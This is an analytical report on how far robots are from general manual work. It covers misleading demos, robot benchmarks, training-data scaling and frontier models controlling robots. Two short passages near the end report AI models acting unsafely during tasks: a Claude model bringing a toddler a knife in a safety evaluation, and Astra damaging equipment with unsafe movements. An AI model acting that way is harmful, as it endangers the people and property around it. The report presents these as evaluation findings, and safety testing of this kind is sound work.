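The easiest trick to spot is **sped-up video**. Robot makers often show bedroom tidying at up to ten times its real speed. SkildAI, an American robotics company, changed the playback speed within its video of a robot putting earphones into their case, which makes the robot's real speed hard to work out. Labeling the playback speed accurately solves the problem, and some companies now do this.

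Editing also hides failures. If a robot succeeds half the time and its maker films five attempts, there is a 97% chance of at least one good take. So Figure's hour-long uncut video of parcel sorting is better evidence than a dozen polished clips, even though the robot was slow and sometimes struggled.

**Resets** are less visible. After each attempt, somebody has to put the objects back where the robot expects them. If a person can fold a towel in 24 seconds but spends 30 seconds laying it out for a robot, they would save time by folding it themselves. Many of the demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed appeared to rely on heavy resets, controlled surroundings and a narrow range of objects.

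Hidden teleoperation has misled even people watching robots in person. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at an event where Elon Musk told guests that Optimus was "not a canned video", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That was true, but people out of sight were largely controlling the robots, according to *The world is just not quite ready for humanoids yet*. A year later, 1X launched Neo as a consumer-ready home robot while a person steered it from off to the side. In *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says that "most of the humanoids you see are being teleoperated" or follow very specific paths and chores.

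The last problem, **training on the same objects shown in the demonstration**, is the hardest to spot because the robot really is doing the task by itself. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lockbox and in a door, which Holson called a "crazy hard precision skill". But it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks and might not be able to open others.

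Small changes in the starting position can matter nearly as much as new objects. A robot that Google DeepMind trained to lace shoes succeeded 70% of the time from an easy starting position after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time from a messy one, even after 3,000. Videos of the two tasks would look much the same to most viewers.

A video of a robot spreading peanut butter with no human operator is still useful, because it shows that the robot's hardware and software can do the task. But it doesn't show how often the robot succeeds, and a success rate measured with one jar in one kitchen can't be assumed to hold for another jar or kitchen.

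### Tests that makers don't run themselves

Independent testing would deal with most of these problems, but it is expensive. A language model can answer thousands of test questions overnight, while testing a robot takes hardware, a room and someone to reset the objects, so testers usually run only a few trials per task.

Two projects try to share the burden of testing. *RoboChallenge* (2025) lets developers test their models online on real machines, starting with a set of tasks called Table30. *RoboArena* (2025) has no standard laboratory. Volunteers in different places compare pairs of models on their own robots, and their judgments are combined into a ranking. This tests transfer better than a fixed set-up does, because the places and objects keep changing. But a ranking only compares the models with one another, so an employer can't tell from it whether the top model is excellent or just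 less bad than the rest.

Rankings also attract cheating once people care about them. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered to judge models for *RoboArena* but often didn't complete their evaluations. If a team completes only the comparisons that suit it, the ranking shifts.

Simulation is cheaper than testing on real robots, but high scores can mislead. On the most popular simulated tests, the leading models score near the maximum, and scores correlate only weakly with performance on real robots unless researchers have matched the simulation to the physical set-up. RoboLab, a simulated test by the chip maker NVIDIA, seems to reflect real performance better, since its ranking closely matches the real-world ranking from *RoboArena*. It is also much harder. In mid-2026 Physical Intelligence's π0, a model from 2024, succeeded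 in 27 of 420 attempts on one group of tasks and in 1 of 220 on another.

Those scores rank near the bottom of the table and don't represent the state of the art. By September a newer model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), had set a record on the same test with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. RoboLab's ranking of models tracks real-world performance, but a model's score isn't the percentage of jobs a robot would complete in a real kitchen.

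Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Such an average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots failed about 5% of the time on T-shirts and about half the time on Holson's challenges, and mixing the two could produce any figure in between. The 88% is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers and whether the robots were real or simulated.

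### Since February 2026

The survey by Rivière and Denain is ten months old, and the most important result since then is about transferring skills between robots. In April, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduced a model that folded laundry on a robot for which the company had no folding data. The training data for folding came from a small, light robot with two arms. The test robot had two heavy industrial arms with imprecise grippers, and copying the small robot's movements would not have worked well. For example, the small robot's operators tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 made the heavy arms grasp the cloth from straight above.

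For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced teleoperators to fold shirts with the heavy arms. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and the model in 80%, a rate that would leave two shirts in every ten to be folded again. This is a fair test of transfer, because both started with experience on the small robot but none of folding with the heavy arms. It doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person using their hands, and the operators would presumably improve with practice.

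π0.7 also made some progress on new tasks. When the company told it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a job it had no demonstrations of, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The engineers then used those spoken instructions to train the upper layer of the software, and the robot could do the task without a coach. Nobody had to steer the arm to teach it.

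It is hard to say how new the task was. The engineers searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related ones from a public dataset. The model had to combine what it learned from these with other skills, which is impressive, but "never seen" is a less exact term than it sounds because nobody can fully check what a huge dataset contains.

Two of the February findings now need revising. Rivière and Denain wrote that models still needed extra training on each hard task to do their best. π0.7 matched Physical Intelligence's own specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes without that extra training, and sometimes worked faster. Rivière and Denain also found no robot that had learned to cook something new by building on old skills. Coaching a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer is a small step in that direction,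 and π0.7 can also peel vegetables, which people had to do for Zippy. Cooking may now deserve the next grade up, though the air fryer task is much simpler than making pasta.

Robots are still less reliable on unfamiliar work than on familiar work. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data but 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. A failure rate of 20–40% is at least 20 times that of a warehouse picking robot. This gap is the best single measure of how far robots are from the capability threshold, which requires them to do unfamiliar work with acceptable reliability. The π0.7 results come from the company's own tests, so an outside tester might find a larger gap.

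Other developers claim similar progress. Generalist says its GEN-1 model reaches 99% reliability, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). In October, Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announced a model that the company says can control unfamiliar two-armed robots on tasks it was never shown. If outside users report success rates that confirm this, π0.7's folding result will look like the start of a trend rather than a lucky case.

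Commercial use has broadened too. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) presents work with nearly 20 companies. In Utah, the firm Actor uses one of the models to run a wheel loader that scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial site. The video is labeled as playing at double speed. No operator sits in the machine, but someone could be watching from elsewhere. Almond, a robot maker in San Francisco, took four days to get its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in the robot's own assembly.

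Four days is fast, which matters for the cost of automating small jobs. But the model still needs training on the new task and can't rely only on what it learned from earlier ones. The companies collect demonstrations of their task, train the model, watch where it fails and collect more. A robot that needs this for every new task could spread through factories, where a job stays the same for months. It would be much less useful for plumbing, where the work changes from one home to the next.

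Deployments can also end quietly. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), a page Amazon published in October 2025, presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. By 25 February 2026, an update at the top of the page said that Amazon no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though its underlying technology would still be used in other systems. A forecast that counted Blue Jay as a working robot would have been wrong by then.

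The evidence is stronger for Amazon's newer model, FAR-1. Amazon said in December 2026 that FAR-1 runs about 500 production robots. That is far more than a pilot with two or three machines, and the company has little reason to keep 500 robots on a model that slows its warehouses down. But 500 robots are only about 0.05% of Amazon's robotic units. The number of picks per human intervention, compared with that of the software FAR-1 replaced, would be a better measure of the model's abilities than the number of robots.

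## Estimating the training data robots need

A sentence on a web page is an example of exactly what a language model has to produce, so developers could train on trillions of words without paying anyone to write them. Ars Technica points out that robot developers have no comparable source of data on how people handle objects. A video of someone opening a jar shows the hand and the lid, but it doesn't show how hard the person gripped or which commands would make a robot's motors do the same.

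The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Science Robotics, 2025). A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset he knew of covered about one year. If robots need as much data as language models did, 2029 looks far too early. But they may need much less, and several companies have since found faster ways to collect it.

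### Where robot data comes from

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* rates four sources of training data by how closely they match the robot, how varied they are and how easily they scale. The table adds a fifth source, working robots, and lists what each source usually lacks, based mostly on Goldberg's article.

| Source | Match to robot | Variety | Ease of scaling | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
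| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low | Natural speed, a feel for force |
| Hand-held or worn devices | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | The robot's own arm and motors |
| First-person video | Low | High | High | Exact movements, force |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High | Accurate friction and contact |
| Robots at work | High | Low at first | Depends on sales | Tasks that robots can't do yet |

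Teleoperation gives developers the data they most want, which is camera images paired with the exact position of every joint. Goldberg compares it to puppetry. The work is laborious, and one operator produces at most an hour of data per hour. Generalist, a company that builds robot foundation models, finds that most teleoperation systems have delays, poor views and no way to feel what the robot is touching. These problems tend to make operators move slowly. 1X (2026), the maker of the Neo home robot, estimates that tasks people consider simple require tens of thousands of hours of robot data.

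Hand-held and worn devices let people record training data without a robot. At Generalist, people wear a pair of pincers to do ordinary manual jobs while sensors record the movements. This is cheaper than using a robot, and people can work at close to their normal speed. But the recording shows only where the pincers went, not how a particular robot arm could get there without its elbow hitting a shelf.

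Video is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, though only some shows people handling things. Recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture is very hard. Most videos also lack labelled actions, as Routray, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *ViPRA*. They and others address this by training a model to predict what will happen next in a video, then using a smaller amount of robot data to teach it which movements produce that result.

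Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but it is much less reliable for manipulation, which depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction that are difficult to measure. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulators are still useful for events that people don't want to stage, such as the robot collisions mentioned in Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), and AI may make them more accurate.

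Deployed robots produce the most realistic data, including mistakes. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour. Most industrial robots are less useful sources because they repeat the same movement all day and their owners save little of the data. Customers may also refuse to share it. NVIDIA says Skild AI trains on data from deployed robots only "where permitted".

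### How error falls as data grows

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as developers add data. The usual form is:

error = (A ÷ D)^α + E

D is the amount of data, and A is a constant that depends on the task. E is the error that would remain however much data the model had. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the error falls as data increases. If E is close to zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, so a small change in α greatly changes the amount of data needed.

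In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) looked for this pattern in 327 papers. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment and used 131 experiments to estimate the exponent for data. The median was 0.217, which means that halving the error takes about 24 times as much data. A robot that fails 20% of the time would need about 24 times its current data to fail 10% of the time, and about 600 times to fail 5%. Sartor and Thompson therefore expect success rates above 99% to be particularly hard to reach.

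The exponent also depended on whether the robot had trained on the task. It averaged 0.389 for familiar tasks and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones, or about 6 and 87 times as much data per halving. The gap is smaller among experiments that fit the curve well, where the figure for unfamiliar tasks falls to about 25 times. Either way, robots need much more data to transfer skills to unfamiliar tasks than to improve at familiar ones, and they can't pass the capability threshold without that transfer.

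These results are now mainly of historical interest. The papers date from 2024 or earlier. The typical experiment increased its data only tenfold, and many experiments had just two or three data points, so extending such a curve a thousandfold is a guess. Sartor and Thompson also conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, but they compare robots' failure rates with language models' errors in predicting text, which are different quantities.

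### Generalist's three models

Companies can now test scaling on far larger datasets. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced a model trained on 270,000 hours of data on people's manual activities in homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

To measure how much the data helped, Generalist trained copies of the model on different amounts of it, then gave every copy the same additional training on 16 sets of tasks. Copies trained on more of the original data had lower error on all 16 sets, roughly as the formula predicts. Error is the difference between the movement the model predicted and the one in the recording, so lower error doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete the task. But success rates also rose on real robots, in comparisons where the evaluators didn't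 know which model they were watching.

More data helped only if the model was big enough. Versions with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist also concludes that the quality and variety of data matter more than its volume. That is plausible, but the evidence it published is thin. Prediction errors for eight mixes of data were within about 5% of one another, and the company didn't say how large each mix was.

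GEN-1 followed in April 2026. It first trained on over 500,000 hours of data, none of it from robots, and then on about one hour of robot data for each new task.

| Task | No prior training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0, and packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without help. If that run was typical, its true success rate for packing blocks is probably above 99.8%. Generalist says that success rates on other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

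The jump in success rate from 64% to 99% didn't come from data alone. If GEN-1 used only slightly more than 500,000 hours, the dataset didn't quite double. With Sartor and Thompson's average exponent of 0.276, that increase would reduce a 36% failure rate to about 30%, but the actual rate fell to 1%. Generalist also used more computing power, better training methods and reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves through its own attempts. Because of these other changes, GEN-1 is only weak evidence that doubling the data makes a robot reliable, though it is good evidence that old scaling curves don't set a limit on progress.

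In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a robot given one demonstration of each task, with no further training, succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. A person records the demonstration, which lasts 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of hand-held grippers. Engineers put the recording into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot attempts the task immediately.

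The average rose to 83% when engineers instead made ten small adjustments to the model's parameters, using five minutes of recordings per task. These tasks are simpler than many of GEN-1's, so the two models' success rates aren't directly comparable.

GEN-1.5 could also depart from what it was shown. After training on demonstrations of someone sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it was able to lift the block with a dustpan and tip it in. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found nothing very similar.

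If this continues, a large dataset collected once could replace most of the data that developers now collect for each job. That would matter most for varied work like plumbing. But a robot that fails 40% of the time isn't ready for such work, and Generalist says skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than those learned through training.

### What robots learn from video

Skild AI's S1, also from August 2026, takes a video of a task as its instruction. The company showed it one video each of potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. None of these tasks was in the training data. They took the robot up to ten minutes. The robot first tried potting the plant 11 minutes after the recording of the video began.

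Skild AI also trained two versions of a model on the same data, one that took written instructions and one that took videos. On familiar tasks, with 1,000 hours of training data, written instructions worked better, at 53% against 43%. On unfamiliar tasks, with 100,000 hours, written instructions reached only 9%, while videos reached 66%. The model with written instructions needed about 380 demonstrations of the new task to match what the other model did with a single video. With 2,000 demonstrations it reached 86%, so the older method is still better when enough data is available.

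The 66% is the success rate per step, and a person stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. Without that help or any second tries, a robot with this success rate would finish a ten-step job less than 2% of the time (0.66¹⁰). The same 100,000 hours of training data gave very different results depending on how people told the robot what to do, so the amount of data a robot needs is not a fixed number of hours.

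Runway, a company known for generating video, trains its Praxis-1 model on large amounts of ordinary video before training it on any robot. In Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), a version trained on 1,000 hours of web video placed objects an average of 16.1 cm from the target. A version trained on video of teleoperated robots did about the same, missing by 16.0 cm. This is encouraging because web video costs almost nothing compared with video of teleoperated robots.

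However, Runway only compared two kinds of video, so it didn't test whether web video can replace recordings of a robot's movements. Both versions of the model also needed additional training before they could control a robot. More video helped only slightly. According to *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, increasing the video from 10 to 1,000 hours reduced the error from about 18 cm to 16 cm, which could still make a robot drop a cup.

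The finished model's results are more impressive than those in that chart. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (November 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on NVIDIA's RoboLab test, compared with 42.9% for FLUX 3 Action. Praxis-1 still fails more than half the time and needs further training for each new robot body.

DYNA Robotics, the towel-folding company, has tested the largest amount of video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the results for its DYNA-2 model, which learned from first-person recordings of people and then received some robot training. Its overall score on 14 tasks rose with each tenfold increase in video:

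| Hours of human video | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1 million | 53% |

The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 80 points to 47, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of only about 0.08. If the trend continued, the 10 million hours that DYNA Robotics is aiming for would raise the score to about 61%. On this evidence, human video alone won't make robots reliable by 2029.

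One task differed sharply from the average. DYNA-2 never turned a key in a lockbox when trained on 100,000 hours of video or less, but succeeded 90% of the time when trained on a million hours. No one could have predicted this jump from the earlier results, which were all zero. Other tasks that robots now always fail may be close to a similar jump or far from one.

### Testing the 100,000-year gap

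Goldberg's figure is roughly right as a measure of text. The largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, as Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot*. At 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token, a person would read 20,000 tokens an hour, or about 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years of nonstop reading.

The 100,000-year gap is 876 million hours, so DYNA's million hours of video equal about 0.1% of it. DYNA's dataset is over a hundred times the size of the one Goldberg used for comparison in 2025, but its videos don't contain the robot movements that Goldberg thinks are necessary.

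Generalist's data collection gives a rough forecast of how much one company could gather by the end of 2029. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would have about 2.4 million hours by then. If its total instead kept doubling every five to six months, as its first two totals imply, it would have somewhat over 100 million. In either case, one company would fall well short of the data robots need.

A fleet of working robots could be much faster. If 100,000 robots each recorded 20 hours a day, they would produce 2 million hours a day and fill the gap in a little over 14 months. At the same rate, the 500 robots that run Amazon's FAR-1 model would take 240 years. To finish by the end of 2029, all 100,000 would have to be at work by October 2028, and developers would still need time to train a model on the results.

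Nobody will buy 100,000 robots just to collect data, so the robots have to do useful work first, which requires some of the skill that the data is supposed to provide. Goldberg proposes starting with a narrow job and combining AI with conventional engineering to make the robot reliable enough to sell. The robot then collects data that helps it learn related jobs, as happened when Ambi moved from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg has a stake in this approach as Ambi's co-founder, but the company's 22 years of data show that it can work.

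People could also do the recording. If 100,000 people wore cameras or pincers for 2,000 working hours a year, they would fill the gap in about four and a half years. That would be too slow to finish by 2029, but twice as many people could do it in time. At an assumed $20 an hour, the recording would cost $17.5 billion, though it could cost much less if people recorded jobs they were already doing.

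All these calculations wrongly treat every hour of data as equally useful. Vedder explains in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that web text worked so well because almost every new page contained something new, once developers had removed the duplicates. A hundred thousand robots folding the same hotel towels would supply the missing hours but add very little useful data after the first few days. Data from two thousand robots, each in a different kitchen, might be more useful.

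### Are hours the right measure?

Reading time is an odd way to compare text with movement. GEN-1.5 produces 100 movement targets a second, or 360,000 an hour, while a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour. If each target counts as much as a token, the gap shrinks from 876 million hours to about 49 million, which the fleet could collect in less than a month. This method errs in the other direction, making the gap too small, because one hundredth of a second of movement is usually almost identical to the next.

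Robots also don't need to learn most of what is in a language model's training data, such as case law or the plots of novels. Many robot models start from a vision-language model that can already recognize objects such as cups. Both points suggest that 100,000 years is too high.

On the other hand, the real requirement could be larger than Goldberg's figure. People often tolerate a chatbot that gets one answer in 20 wrong, but a robot that breaks one plate in 20 is useless. Robots also have different arms and grippers, so an hour of data recorded on one may be less useful for training another.

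A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of the time in GEN-1's dataset, and has far more manual skill than GEN-1. So it must be possible to learn manual skills from much less than 100,000 years of experience. But people start with an evolved brain and body. They can also feel what they touch and try again when they fail, while most robot datasets lack both touch and retries.

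### More data or different data

Vedder argues that a large enough volume of data will suffice, and that robots will follow language models, first by imitating huge numbers of recordings and then by practising in simulation. Generalist's results support part of this view. The longer GEN-1.5 trained, the less additional data it needed for each new task, and the company does not yet see where the improvement will level off. The supply of data is also growing quickly. *DreamDojo*, a research project presented at a 2026 conference, described its 44,000 hours of first-person video as the largest dataset of its kind, and DYNA's collection is more than 20 times as big.

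The opposing argument is that most of these recordings omit information a robot needs, so more of them won't help. Force is the clearest example. A video can show a sponge flattening, but a bolt looks the same whether it is barely tight or about to snap. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discusses friction and touch as reasons robots have not had a breakthrough like ChatGPT.

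This argument has weakened, since robots with only cameras completed some of Holson's challenges that he had expected to need touch. Cameras may be enough for a large share of household and warehouse tasks. They are least likely to be enough when the important forces are hidden, such as when a plumber tightens a joint behind a wall.

Robots also need data on how to recover from rare failures. If a mistake happens once in 100,000 attempts and a model needs 100 examples to learn how to recover, a robot would have to make 10 million attempts, which would take about 167,000 hours at one a minute. That is a third as many hours as GEN-1's whole dataset, just to cover one type of failure in one task. A fleet of 100,000 robots doing that task could collect the examples in under two hours, so fleets are much better at finding rare failures than at providing variety. People wearing cameras can't supply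 these examples, because they seldom make the mistakes a robot makes.

Developers can also use robots' failures as training data. They usually discard flawed recordings because a model that imitates them learns to repeat the mistakes. The model in *LDA-1B* (2026) also learns to predict the consequences of actions, and it gained 10% when its training included low-quality recordings. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used models trained on human video to propose corrections after a robot failed. Training on those corrections raised the success rate from 40% to 81% across seven real tasks.

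A shortage of data probably won't stop robots from learning many short, visible handling tasks by the end of 2029. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each of its best tasks, and the datasets behind such models are growing fast. A shortage is more likely to limit robots in varied work that leaves little room for error. For example, a nurse helping a patient out of bed feels the patient's weight shift before it is visible, and a million hours of video may contain very few falls.

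## Judging how far general-purpose AI can speed up robotics

General-purpose AI might offer a way around the shortage of robot training data. Amelia Michael made the case in August 2026 in FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026). The argument has four steps:

1. Robots currently gain little from frontier models. Developers build on small vision-language models, such as the one with 3 billion parameters inside Physical Intelligence's π0. Once such a model can identify the objects on a table, a smarter one adds little to the robot's movements.
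2. Above some level of ability, a frontier model could do much more. It could steer robots itself, build realistic simulators, work out the missing movements in existing video, or invent better training methods.
3. None of these would necessarily require much new data from real robots.
4. Robotics could therefore improve suddenly, and forecasts that extend today's scaling trends could be too slow.

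Michael thinks this is possible but not certain. Robots may need data that people can only collect slowly, for instance through teleoperation. Coding agents had not dramatically sped up robotics by August, despite being very useful in neighbouring fields, and Michael takes this as possible evidence that real-world data is hard to replace. Ordinary VLA training might also reach human-level skill first, which would make help from frontier models largely irrelevant.

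Michael doesn't say how capable a model would have to be, so a failure by today's models can't refute the argument. Looking at the evidence for each route separately makes the argument easier to judge.

### Anthropic's tests of direct control

The best evidence available in August was *Claude plays robotics*, in which Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models for Anthropic. The models controlled robots in four ways. The robots included simple simulated systems such as a pendulum, a simulated arm, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, and simulated and real four-legged robots.

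| Control method | What the language model does | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Chooses each force or small movement | Completed 0–5.5% of arm tasks |
| Programming | Writes a controller that then runs by itself | Balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Training | Designs and runs the training of a new controller | Never got the humanoid to stand up |
| Supervision | Gives commands to a trained controller | Walked a four-legged robot through simple courses |

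The composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for the newer Mythos Preview. The score averages very different tasks, so a score three times as high doesn't mean the newer model completed three times as many tasks.

Speed is a serious problem for direct control. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model worked out its next command, so their results for legged robots show what the models could do if they were fast enough.

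A fixed arm can wait between movements, so a model's slowness doesn't explain the low success rates on arm tasks. Much of the difficulty was in judging where objects were. When the researchers added a cursor that the model could place on an object to read its distance, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

Supervision works better because the trained controller handles the fast joint movements. The language model only has to choose a direction or the next step, which it can do every few seconds.

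But when supervising a VLA on familiar robot-arm tasks, Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode the VLA's proposed movements too often. On three new tasks that the VLA could not do, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts.

### Frontier models since September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 17 days after FAI published Michael's essay. It was unexpectedly good at controlling robots, as Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a pair of arms. Astra specified where each gripper should go, and conventional software calculated the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, while the best of the 40 trained robot models on the public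 leaderboard reached 19.3%.

OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts with the same software. This looks like the kind of jump Michael described, so the first step of the argument is already partly out of date. The comparison with trained robot models is less direct, because Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring.

Astra did much worse on some tasks than its average. It succeeded in 4% of attempts on precision tasks, and it never completed a tile-placing task that one trained model completed 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra's unsafe movements damaged equipment.

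Better software around the model helped a great deal. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) used the same Astra model and reached 43.3% success on a smaller selection of RoboDojo attempts covering all 42 tasks. Its software let the model keep every earlier image, stopped each movement after 0.8 seconds so that the model could look again, added depth estimates, and let the model write code to calculate where objects were. None of this required training on robot data.

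Each attempt cost at least $12.53, and the benchmark allows only about 20 seconds of robot movement, so an hour of movement would cost more than $2,000. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra took an average of 28 minutes per RoboDojo attempt, more than ten times as long as a family of trained robot models. Prices and delays may fall quickly. For now, this approach is useful for testing what a model can do, but it is too expensive and slow for running a warehouse.

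Other developers' models have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four frontier models on another simulated benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tied with Astra overall. The four scored 86–99% on following instructions but 39–47% on general manipulation, where leading trained robot models scored 63–66%. A small pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) also found that Astra was a capable planner but that physical execution held it back.

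Results are similarly uneven when models control a whole humanoid robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised a simulated task five times, kept its notes and code, and was then tested in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, but together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts and no laundry into the washing machine.

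The most encouraging result comes from XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company that tests models on real two-armed robots, running 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

The failure rate fell from 80.4% to 58.8% in two months, a drop of about 27%. If it kept falling by 27% every two months, it would reach 1% after roughly another 26 months, in early 2029. Two data points can't establish a trend, and the last failures may be much harder to remove than the first. The tasks are also short and take place at a prepared workstation. Still, a forecast based only on how much robot data companies collect would miss this improvement.

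Steering a robot also requires judgement about what is safe. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put recent Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in situations designed to expose failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, though the models nearly always behaved well when given the same situations as text. The models often misunderstood their surroundings, which better motor control alone would not fix.

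### AI-built simulators and existing video

Simulators are still unreliable for teaching manipulation because friction and contact are hard to model. Michael suggests that a frontier model could infer how real objects behave and build more accurate simulations.

*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026) describes an early example. Lingxiao Guo gave the AI model Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot. Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene, handled its physical properties and produced a simulation that could replay the robot's movements and model contact. If this works widely, developers could cheaply create simulated copies of thousands of kitchens and workshops. To test such a copy properly, they would need to train a robot only in the simulation and see whether it succeeds in the original room.

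Language models were already being used this way in 2024. *SimEX* (2026), which combines automated robot research with simulation, cites two systems from that year. Eureka used a language model to design rewards for robot training, and DrEureka used one to help transfer skills from simulation to real robots. Neither led to robots that could do most manual work, so a new demonstration in simulation shouldn't change a forecast much until the method improves real robots.

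There is less support for the idea that frontier models can recover movements from video. Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on five simulated tasks. It succeeded 64% of the time both without a demonstration and with frames from a video demonstration. When they added a record of the robot's movements, which ordinary video lacks, success rose to 82%.

Even movement data doesn't always help. In Zhang and colleagues' larger test, giving Astra a demonstration with images and gripper positions lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%. But these experiments tested whether a model could copy one example. A model might still label a huge video collection well enough to train a different robot, which would be closer to what Michael has in mind.

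### AI agents that run robot experiments

Frontier models can also do some of the work of robotics engineers. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2026), by Ilie, Freeman and Troy, Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog without human help. It was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the same tasks less than a year earlier. An older Claude model had struggled even to connect to the robot. The human participants were Anthropic employees without robotics expertise, so the result is better evidence about routine engineering than about research.

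ENPIRE, a system from NVIDIA and two universities, comes closer to research. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave coding agents real two-armed robots and had them improve the robots' skills in two stages:

1. With human feedback, the agents write software that limits the robot to safe movements, checks whether an attempt succeeded and resets the objects.
2. The agents then work alone. They read papers, change the training code, run the robot, study its failures and try again.

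The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, but the robot could retry up to eight times. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a robot that succeeded on about 40% of tries could reach 99% this way. The robots did learn from their failed tries, which is a useful skill, but the result isn't comparable with 99% success on the first attempt.

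Adding robots saved time, with diminishing returns. One robot took about five hours to learn to push a T-shaped block into place, while eight took about two, so total robot time rose from five hours to 16. The robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or reviewed one another's work, and the agents' computing costs grew faster than the number of robots.

The same block task shows why simulation can't yet replace real trials. All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues tested solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the robot's behaviour varied between attempts.

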